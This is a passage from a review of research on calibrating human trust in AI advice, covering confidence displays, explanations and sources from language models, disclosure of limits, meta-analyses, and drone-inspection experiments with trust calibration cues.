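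Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the system's confidence didn't fit its advice, although nobody had told them about the calibration. The results could also arise if participants took the confidence labels at face value. Calibrated labels were high for correct recommendations and low for wrong ones, and miscalibrated labels were the reverse. People who trusted the labels would therefore do better with calibrated labels and worse with miscalibrated ones, without noticing any mismatch.

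The ratings also suggest that people responded mainly to apparent certainty. On a four-point scale of usefulness, calibrated advice scored 2.21 on average and miscalibrated advice 2.09, a significant but tiny difference. Advice given with high confidence scored 2.48, and advice given with low confidence scored 1.87. If a company chose its confidence display based on how useful users rated the advice, it might end up with a system that always sounds confident.

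The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence for displays. All of the advice came with a label, so we can't tell whether even accurate labels were better than none, and some of the 20 points must come from getting advice at all. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could have affected the results. The calibrated labels were also better than any real system could guarantee, because the experimenters assigned them knowing which recommendations were correct. When a real system gives a well-calibrated score of 80%, it is still wrong one time in five. On whether displays prevent misplaced trust or correct it, the labels were present from the first puzzle, and the procedure that Fregosi and colleagues describe has no step in which participants learn the right answers.

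The labels were phrases rather than percentages, partly because people interpret percentages differently. Fregosi and colleagues point out that earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. The results may therefore be relevant to chatbots that express uncertainty in words, although a chatbot's wording is much more varied than three fixed phrases.

Some evidence also suggests that honest confidence figures are not always best. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI system appear more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy. An inflated score can compensate when people routinely give good advice too little weight. But the designer must know which way users err, and the same inflation would do harm in cases where the system is wrong and the user would otherwise have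 been right.

### When a display helps

A confidence display should be accurate, and researchers have a standard way of measuring this, the expected calibration error. They sort a system's outputs into groups by displayed confidence, compare the confidence with the actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences:

expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of outputs in a group and N is the total. A score of zero means that outputs with a displayed confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other figure.

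But a low error isn't enough to make a display useful. For example, the drone's automatic inspection is right on 95% of stretches in dry weather and 55% in rain, and it rains half the time. Its operator gets 80% right by eye in any weather. She believes whatever the display shows and chooses the method that seems more accurate.

| Displayed confidence | Calibration error | Her choice in dry weather | Her choice in rain | Stretches right |
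|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% all the time | 0 | by eye | by eye | 80% |
| 95% dry, 55% rain | 0 | automatic | by eye | 87.5% |
| 95% dry, 65% rain | 0.05 | automatic | by eye | 87.5% |
| 55% dry, 95% rain | 0.40 | by eye | automatic | 67.5% |
| 95% dry, 55% rain, but she gets only 50% right by eye | 0 | automatic | automatic | 75% |

The constant figure of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator decide when to use the drone. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group had this kind of information. The operator never uses the drone, even in dry weather, when its work is excellent. A display that overstates the drone's accuracy in rain by ten points is less accurate by the standard measure but far more useful, because the figure still falls below 80% when it should. Small errors matter only if they push the figure across the point at which she should change her behaviour.

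A display with large errors can be worse than no display. If it shows high reliability in weather where the automation performs badly, and low reliability where it performs well, a driver would do better to trust her own eyes, and the more closely she follows the figures, the worse she does. Such a complete reversal is unlikely, but a confidence score can go wrong in much the same way in conditions that its designers did not test. If the software mistakes reflections on a wet road for sound tarmac, it may be most confident where it is least accurate. A cue triggered by the same score would fail along with the display.

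An accurate display that changes with the weather makes no difference to the decisions of the operator who gets only half of the stretches right by eye, because the drone is better than she is even in rain. The display might make her appropriately worried about the results, but she has no better way of getting them. McGuirl and Sarter's instructors could fly the aircraft themselves, and Helldin's drivers could take the wheel. The puzzle solvers had much less to fall back on, because they were seldom right alone and still had four other answers to choose from when they rightly rejected a recommendation.

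## Experiments and reviews on explanations

A user can learn from a confidence figure how much to doubt an answer, but not whether the answer is right. An explanation might let her find out, as an outlined patch does for the drone operator. In many of the experiments that tested this idea, explanations made no difference or made people accept more advice, including wrong advice.

### Early results

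*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped people calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

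Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a more worrying result with interpretable models, whose workings a user can follow. People given this extra information became less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes, according to a summary by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested information overload as the reason. If they are right, showing people less might help, because overloaded users can miss vital information even when it is on the screen.

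An experiment that compares explained advice only with no advice can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment that can. People made two-choice decisions about real-world data with no AI prediction, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports similar results for visual reasoning tasks. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, and the other kinds of support shown with it did not differ significantly from one another.

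Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* as evidence that explanations don't automatically help in this way and sometimes increase over-reliance. They also describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions. Predictions from a systematically biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

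This last result is important because clinicians know enough to object to a bad prediction. But for an explanation to prevent an error, a clinician would have to notice that the model was relying on the wrong thing, set its prediction aside and make the diagnosis herself, and the explanation can help at most with the first step.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Participants in their experiments solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system, and the researchers measured how often participants accepted a wrong prediction. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that explanations help when they make verifying an answer less effort than accepting it blindly, which fits the cost-benefit account of checking.

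Suppose software reports that you can reach exit B of a maze from the start. If it draws the route, you can check within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. If it gives a written explanation that it compared several corridors and found B the most promising, you still have to solve the maze yourself to check the answer. Both explanations might be accurate, but when the answer is wrong, the drawn route has to cross a wall somewhere, while the written explanation reads just as well as it would if the answer were right.

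The drawn route helps people check the answer, but the sentence can only persuade them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw a similar distinction for chatbots in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They think links to sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Persuasive explanations can improve a user's decisions even when they don't help her spot errors. For example, if an adviser is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a user accepts half of its recommendations, whether correct or wrong, she makes 50 right decisions. If persuasive explanations lead her to accept 70% of both kinds, she makes 62 (56 by accepting correct advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice). She now accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, but she gains more from accepting correct advice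 she would have rejected. This could matter in medicine. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which discarding correct advice was a more common and more serious failure than accepting wrong advice.

If a person only wants to check an answer, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes what the software really did. A route that avoids every wall proves that you can reach exit B, even if the software guessed. An accurate account of what the software did matters much more if the person wants to know whether the software is biased or can be trusted on the next maze. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, and so give people unjustified confidence.

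Mazes are also unusually easy to check. Doctors can't check most diagnoses as easily as a path through a maze, and a forecast may be impossible to check until the event happens. The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but not how many real tasks allow explanations that are this easy to check.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and the explanations are fluent whether or not the answers are right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such explanations affect reliance. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population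 live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response gave an answer either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

The explanations gave supporting details for an answer. Kim and colleagues do not claim that these details describe how a model reached it. They produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and why the incorrect answer was correct.

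The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own. The last two columns follow from those percentages.

| What Theta gave | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right answers overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
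| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ is strange because it means people accepted wrong answers more readily than correct ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. They note that the negative d′ reflects their choice of questions and is not a general finding.

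Explanations made participants more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. The increase was larger for correct answers, so participants with explanations got slightly more questions right overall. But explanations also made errors harder to discover later. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

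When Theta gave sources without an explanation, people accepted more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. They also took longer, especially when Theta was wrong, with the average time rising from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Kim and colleagues think some participants found a conflict between Theta's answer and the sources and spent the extra time resolving it. Adding sources is still only adding information, so this result counts against relying on explanations but does not show that people also need a cue.

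Yet participants clicked on a source in only 26% of the cases where they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Even they usually ended up with the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were real and tended to be accurate.

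Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, suspect that the sources in this experiment worked more through their credibility than through their content. But credible links also appeared beside wrong answers, and people accepted fewer of those answers. If only credibility mattered, they should have accepted more.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers, raising acceptance of them from 68.2% to 76.9%. But if the percentages in the table stayed the same for a more accurate model, people would answer more questions correctly with both explanations and sources than with sources alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. These figures are rough, because people would probably behave differently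 with a better model. Still, a company that judged its chatbot by users' average accuracy might keep the persuasive explanations, even though they would make users more likely to accept its occasional errors.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one of them, Theta's claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions, and participants may have found those three easier for other reasons. Even if the effect is real, it depends on a visible contradiction, so the same errors would be harder to catch in consistent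 explanations.

### Evidence next to the answer

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was spent building it. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, a third group read a sentence that repeated the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

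| Group | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the system's predictions, whether those were correct or wrong. The values of d′, calculated here from the percentages, are almost identical. Warren and colleagues had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but found no reliable evidence that they did. The kind of explanation had no effect on confidence or trust either.

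The explanations did reduce how much people read. Participants without explanations were much more likely to open all of the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), but their decisions were of about the same quality. Some participants described the explanations as useful summaries, and the explanations are worth having for that purpose because they save reading without making decisions worse, even if they do nothing to correct reliance.

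Across all three groups, people named the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions, 67.8% of the time. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants evaluate the system's output whatever explanation they had. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

The participants opened far more documents than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Putting the documents in the same window probably helped, though the two experiments differed in many other ways. In early trials of the task, people had to judge whether the claim was true, and they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI system. The researchers then had participants choose between using the prediction and doing more research,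 with a limit of five minutes per claim. Participants who chose more research never had to do it. At work, where somebody would have to, people might accept more of the wrong predictions.

Participants who trusted the system more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). These correlations are small, and they don't show which came first. But if trust leads people to skip the evidence, the users who most need to check it will be the least likely to do so. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 between trust and actual reliance for all participants together, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results are hard to reconcile because the groups barely differed.

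### Disclosing a system's limits

Designers can also explain where a system goes wrong before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), with 418 people in the UK and a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. Each participant judged 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction.

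The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. The first group saw no examples of predictions, the second saw confident examples, the third saw unconfident examples, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how likely it was to be accurate. They also completed a general questionnaire about their trust in the system before and after the task. The disclosure of limits affected the ratings of individual predictions but not the questionnaire scores, where the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' initial trust. Examples without the disclosure made little difference, whether they showed the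 system at its best or its worst.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between each person's ratings and six indicators of the system's performance, such as its accuracy. After the same kind of adjustment, the group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues call these differences inconsistent, so this is weak evidence that disclosure helps.

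One reason may be that participants could not apply what they had learned. Someone who knows that small distortions can change a prediction still can't tell which predictions would change. Blanchard and colleagues describe more encouraging experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three tasks, these descriptions helped people check errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A user who learns that a system often fails on a certain kind of image can be careful when she sees one.

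Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, contrary to what Ventura and colleagues had predicted. But the participants had little evidence to learn from, because they did not find out the true diagnoses and few people can recognize a melanoma from a photograph.

Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of 15 images a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did (about 31% compared with 3% for case-by-case trust). They take this to mean that people noticed how well the system was doing. Some of this effect may come from how calibration was measured. The system's accuracy differed between sets, so the distance between rating and accuracy would have varied even if everyone had given every set the same rating. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

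All of these measures are ratings, and participants never had to act on a prediction, so the results concern trust and don't show how disclosure affects reliance. The three case-by-case ratings were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), which suggests that participants hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate.

### Reviews and a reanalysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared how well people performed with an AI system to how well the people or the AI performed alone, whichever was better. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), so a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

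On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence information made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on both.

The analysis does not rule out an effect of explanations on reliance. It compares experiments that differed in many ways besides the explanations, and it measures people's performance, not how much wrong advice they accepted. An explanation that led people to accept more correct advice and more wrong advice, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, could change reliance considerably while leaving performance almost unchanged.

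When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of Cabrera's tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations that rely on the user's judgment may help least when the user depends most on the AI.

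A newer analysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to explanations. It recorded whether participants found out the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In a typical study, people did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice or feedback.

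When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no such difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

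This makes sense if people have to learn how to read an explanation. A drone operator who sees an outlined patch and then finds out whether it was a pothole can learn over time that long, thin outlines are usually shadows. Without that feedback, she can only go by how convincing the outline looks. In three studies with data for each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI as long as they had informative signals.

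But the favourable estimate comes from 24 of the 370 results in the meta-analysis, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if those experiments confirm the pattern, feedback is often slow or missing in ordinary use, as it is for the drone operator.

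The way researchers measure trust has also made the evidence on explanations hard to use. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed attempts to calibrate trust, screening more than 1,000 papers and keeping 96. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, without considering how well the system performed. They found that the way the remaining studies measured calibration often limited what they could show, and none of the 96 papers reported a field study. Mehrotra and colleagues, who reviewed research from 2012 to June 2022, report that researchers also disagree about how to define appropriate trust.

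Wischnewski and colleagues also classify calibration methods as static or adaptive, depending on whether they adjust as people use the system. The explanations that Kim, Warren and their colleagues tested were static, as were the introductions in the skin-lesion study. Participants received them from the start, regardless of how they behaved, so these experiments concern prevention and don't show whether an explanation would work better on someone who had just shown signs of over-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that when a person and a system work on a task together, unusually low or high engagement from the person might be one such sign and a good moment to intervene.

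## The drone experiments on trust calibration cues

Unusually high or low engagement might be a sign of misplaced trust, but engagement is hard to measure. Okamura and Yamada instead recorded whether the user pressed the button for automatic or manual inspection, which is much easier. Their experiments also tested whether misplaced trust can be corrected, which most research on displays and explanations doesn't do. Participants first saw the drone do well. A storm then made it unreliable, and a cue appeared only if they kept relying on it.

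### Detecting misplaced trust from choices

The method compares four probabilities:

- A, the drone's actual chance of inspecting a stretch correctly
- T, the user's estimate of A, which is her trust in the drone
- M, the user's actual chance of inspecting a stretch correctly by eye
- C, the user's estimate of M, which is her confidence in herself

On the usual definition, a user over-trusts the drone when T is greater than A. But nobody can observe T directly, so Okamura and Yamada replaced this with a definition in two parts. A user over-trusts the drone if

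T > C and M > A

so she thinks the drone is better at the task when she is better herself. She under-trusts it if

T < C and M < A

The system infers the first part of each condition from her choice. If she picks automatic inspection, it assumes that she expects the drone to do better than she would. The second part has to come from knowledge of the task, such as how well the drone and an average person inspect roads in the rain.

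The new definition can give different results from the usual one. Suppose a drone is right 50% of the time in a storm, but the operator thinks it is right 75% of the time and that she would be right 80% of the time. She badly overestimates the drone but still inspects by eye, so the system detects nothing, which is harmless because she made the right choice. Another operator knows that her drone is right 70% of the time, but thinks she would be right only 60% of the time by eye, when she would actually be right 80% of the time. She picks automatic inspection, and the system classifies her as over-trusting the drone, although she judges the drone accurately and underestimates herself. A cue that made her doubt the drone might lead her to the right choice through a false belief.

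Because one wrong choice could be a slip, the system shows a cue only if the user picks the less accurate method at the current checkpoint and also did so at one or both of the previous two. For example, if a storm starts after checkpoint 6 and the user chooses automatic inspection at 7, manual at 8 and automatic at 9, she gets a cue at 9, just after she presses the button.

### Four cues in one storm

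Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online. They told participants that inspection by eye had an average success rate of 75%, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather. After three practice checkpoints, participants inspected six more in good weather, when the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. An indicator in the bottom left corner of the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

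One group had only this indicator. Each of the other four groups also got one kind of cue when the system detected over-trust:

- a red warning triangle, pointing down
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz
- a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with an unhappy cartoon face

The visible cues stayed near the automatic inspection button for two seconds. None of them gave any information about the drone's accuracy.

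Seventy-eight people steered the drone away from the checkpoints by mistake and ran out of time, so Okamura and Yamada analysed the remaining 116. The storm figures in the table cover checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Group | People | Manual choices in good weather | Manual choices in the storm | d′ in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
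| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Speech balloon | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Unhappy drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

People who had only the indicator hardly changed their behaviour when the storm came. People who also had the verbal cue chose manual inspection on 63% of stretches, significantly more than the 22% with the indicator alone. Their d′ was also significantly higher. (Here d′ measures how well the person and the drone together told potholes from sound road, not how well the person told the drone's good results from its bad ones.)

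The evidence for the triangle, the tone and the unhappy drone is weaker. The groups given these cues each chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than before it, and the group without a cue did not. Okamura and Yamada count this in favour of all four cues, but a significant increase in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the increases differ. When they compared the groups directly, none of these three differed significantly from the group without a cue. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

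Okamura and Yamada suggest that the verbal cue did best because only its message mentioned a choice, which may have helped people work out what to do next. They think the noise of the thunder and the drone may have made the tone less effective. They tentatively advise designers to make cues noticeable and connect them to the user's next possible action.

However, the verbal group may have been relying on the drone less even before its first cue. At the ninth checkpoint, the third in the storm, the system detected over-trust in 48% of the people assigned to the verbal cue and 78% of those assigned to the triangle. Okamura and Yamada write that no cues appeared from the seventh to the ninth checkpoint, which would mean the difference came before any cue. But the algorithm in their paper could show a cue as early as the eighth checkpoint, and an early cue might explain the verbal group's lower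 figure.

Another concern is that 40% of the participants dropped out after Okamura and Yamada had randomly assigned them to groups. The final groups range from 18 to 29 people, although differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The people who stayed were presumably better at steering the drone and may have had more attention left for an indicator or a cue.

### How much the verbal cue gained

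Participants who inspected by eye in the storm were right 86% of the time. If m is the share of stretches that a group inspects by eye, its expected accuracy in the storm is

m × 0.86 + (1 − m) × 0.50

| | Share inspected by eye | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Indicator and verbal cue | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Always by eye | 1.00 | 0.86 | – |

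The expected and observed figures are close, so the change in choices is enough to explain the gain. There is no need to suppose that the cue made people better at spotting potholes. It closed about half of the gap between what people achieved with the indicator alone and what they could have achieved by always working by eye:

(0.63 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.53

This fraction would be the same for any manual accuracy above the drone's. That is reassuring because the 86% figure comes only from stretches that participants chose to inspect by eye, and those who did so most often may have been unusually good at it.

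Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.18), but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Each person inspected only six stretches in the period that Okamura and Yamada analysed, so the expected gain from the verbal cue was less than one extra correct inspection per person. We should probably give more weight to people's choices of method. If they switched from a method that was right 50% of the time to one that was right 86% of the time, their accuracy should have improved, even if six results each were too few to show it.

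Time pressure could explain some of the continued use of automatic inspection. Participants had 510 seconds for 22 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint 10. At that pace, a participant who used the drone for the six stretches in good weather and her own eyes for the other 16 would need

6 × 20 + 16 × 25 = 520 seconds

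and would just miss the limit. But she would have time to inspect 14 of the 16 by eye, so the limit alone can't explain why people without a cue did this so seldom. Okamura and Yamada add that people who saw cues switched to manual inspection even though it was slower.

They also suggest accounting for such preferences by multiplying the manual success rate by a coefficient, γ. A value below 1 represents a reluctance to do the task by hand. In the storm, with success rates of 0.86 for manual inspection and 0.50 for automatic, automatic inspection would be the better choice only if γ were below 0.58.

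### When the weather changes twice

The first experiment ended in the storm, so it can't distinguish people who had calibrated their trust from people who had simply become suspicious of the drone, because both would inspect by eye. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, report a follow-up in which 70 people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after the eighth and the sixteenth. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in storms.

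All participants had the reliability indicator, and some also had the verbal cue. This time the cue appeared after repeated wrong choices of either kind, including manual inspection in good weather. To check which choice was wrong, Okamura and Yamada had 32 other people inspect everything by eye. Those 32 were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in storms.

| Weather | Verbal cue | Manual choices, checkpoints 1–8 | Manual choices, checkpoints 9–16 | Manual choices, checkpoints 17–24 |
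|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People who were given the cue and started in good weather shifted towards manual inspection during the storm and back towards the drone when the weather cleared. General suspicion of the drone would not produce this pattern. The cue may also have helped them return to the drone, since it appeared after 19% of choices at checkpoints 19 to 21, soon after the storm.

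The group that went through two storms without a cue fits least well with the claim that a display isn't enough. Their share of manual choices rose from 32% in the first storm to 63% in the second, a significant increase, and close to the 71% of the group with the cue. Okamura and Yamada think that 16 checkpoints gave these participants enough time to learn about the drone and its surroundings. They had also suggested that people without a cue in the first experiment might have changed their behaviour if it had lasted longer. If they are right, a reliability display combined with experience can correct over-trust, but too slowly to help much in the first storm, though an operator who has flown drones for a season has probably been through several.

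The cue also made no difference to manual choices in the first block for people who began in a storm (45% with it and 46% without). These people had never seen the drone do well. People without a cue who had first seen eight stretches of good weather chose manual inspection on only 28% of stretches in their storm. Good experiences with the drone seem to have led people to over-trust it, as Okamura and Yamada intended. But the instructions may have contributed. According to Okamura's thesis, people who began in good weather read that the drone's reliability was almost perfect, while people who began in a storm read only that it was accurate.

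As in the first experiment, much of the argument depends on one group changing significantly and another not. Okamura and Yamada tested changes within each group but did not directly compare people who had the cue with people who didn't. Among people who began in good weather, those with and without the cue differed by 22 percentage points in the storm, about twice the standard error of that difference. Among people who began in a storm, the difference in good weather was 10 points, less than its standard error. There is therefore moderate evidence that the cue corrects over-trust, but only weak evidence that it corrects under-trust.

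The performance results are inconclusive. Okamura and Yamada describe people with the cue as more robust because their d′ did not fall significantly when the good weather ended, but it started lower (1.46, compared with 1.67 without the cue). The conference paper gives d′ in that storm as 1.29 with the cue and 1.02 without it, while the thesis gives 1.25 and 1.12 for the same experiment.

### Cues during flight

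Inspecting a road involves separate choices, but a driver or pilot can take over from an automated system at any moment. For the third experiment in his thesis, Okamura had 32 people fly a drone along a 10-kilometre course in good weather, then a storm, then good weather again. The autopilot flew unless they pressed a cursor key. Every 0.12 seconds, the system recorded whether the person or the autopilot was in control, and it treated whichever had flown for most of the last 12 seconds as the person's choice. If that choice was wrong, a message appeared in front of the drone warning that the choice might not be appropriate.

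The autopilot succeeded 93% of the time in the first stretch of good weather, 69% in the storm and 91% in the second stretch of good weather. Another 20 people who flew by hand throughout succeeded about 80% of the time in any weather. So participants should have relied on the autopilot in good weather and taken over in the storm.

People without the cue flew by hand 67% of the time in the first part of the course, 69% in the storm and 57% in the last part. For people with the cue, the figures were 51%, 74% and 48%. The two groups behaved similarly in the storm, and most of the difference came from people without the cue taking over when the autopilot was doing well. Under-trust was therefore the bigger problem here, whereas over-trust had been in the inspection experiments. Forty per cent of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Okamura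 infers that the drone's movements affected their trust more than the indicator did.

The average distance from the centre of the course was 3.51 metres without the cue and 2.39 metres with it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, and people flying only by hand averaged 3.06. People without the cue would therefore have done better on average if they had left the autopilot to fly the whole course. People with the cue did better than either the autopilot or human pilots alone, but the groups are too small to be sure. Okamura reports that the cue's effect on flight errors was 2.77 standard deviations, which would be very large, but the group averages and standard errors imply about 0.9.

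Okamura thinks the verbal cue had a weaker effect here than in the inspection experiments because people had to read it while steering. He suggests a sound or a picture might work better during flight.

### What the indicator left out

In a later article on the inspection and flight tasks, Okamura and Yamada (2020) conclude that a cue can promote trust calibration more effectively than "a traditional system transparency approach". The transparency they tested was mainly the reliability indicator, which didn't explain how the drone works. It didn't show that rain blurs the camera image, what kinds of potholes the software tends to miss or how confident the software was about each stretch. Okamura acknowledges that the display in the flight experiment was rather simple, and recommends adding information about the system's intent, plans and processes.

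Even as a reliability display, the indicator could have been more prominent. It was in a corner of the screen, while the cues in the inspection task appeared next to the button people had just pressed. A larger indicator beside the buttons might have had some of the same effect as the cues. Okamura and Yamada point out that the darkness and thunder made the weather change very noticeable, but people can notice a storm without noticing that a number or a bar has changed. The researchers recorded key presses and mouse clicks, which don't show whether participants looked at the indicator.

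Everyone who got a cue also had the indicator, so the experiments compare a display with a display plus a cue, not with a cue alone. The cue may have worked by prompting people to check the indicator, in which case it would be useless without one, or people may have responded to the message alone. A group with cues and no indicator could have helped to separate these possibilities.

### Whether the timing mattered

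Okamura and Yamada believe that cues work because they appear straight after a wrong choice, so people can more easily tell what the cues refer to. Their experiments can't show this, because no group got the same message at random or fixed times. A balloon at every fourth checkpoint, or a single message when the storm began, might have worked as well.

One way to test whether the timing of the cues matters would be to pair participants. One person in each pair would get cues when the system detected misplaced trust, and the other would get them at the same checkpoints, whatever she had chosen. Both would see the same number of messages, so any difference between them would come from how well the messages fitted their own choices. Okamura and Yamada also call for experiments with different timings.

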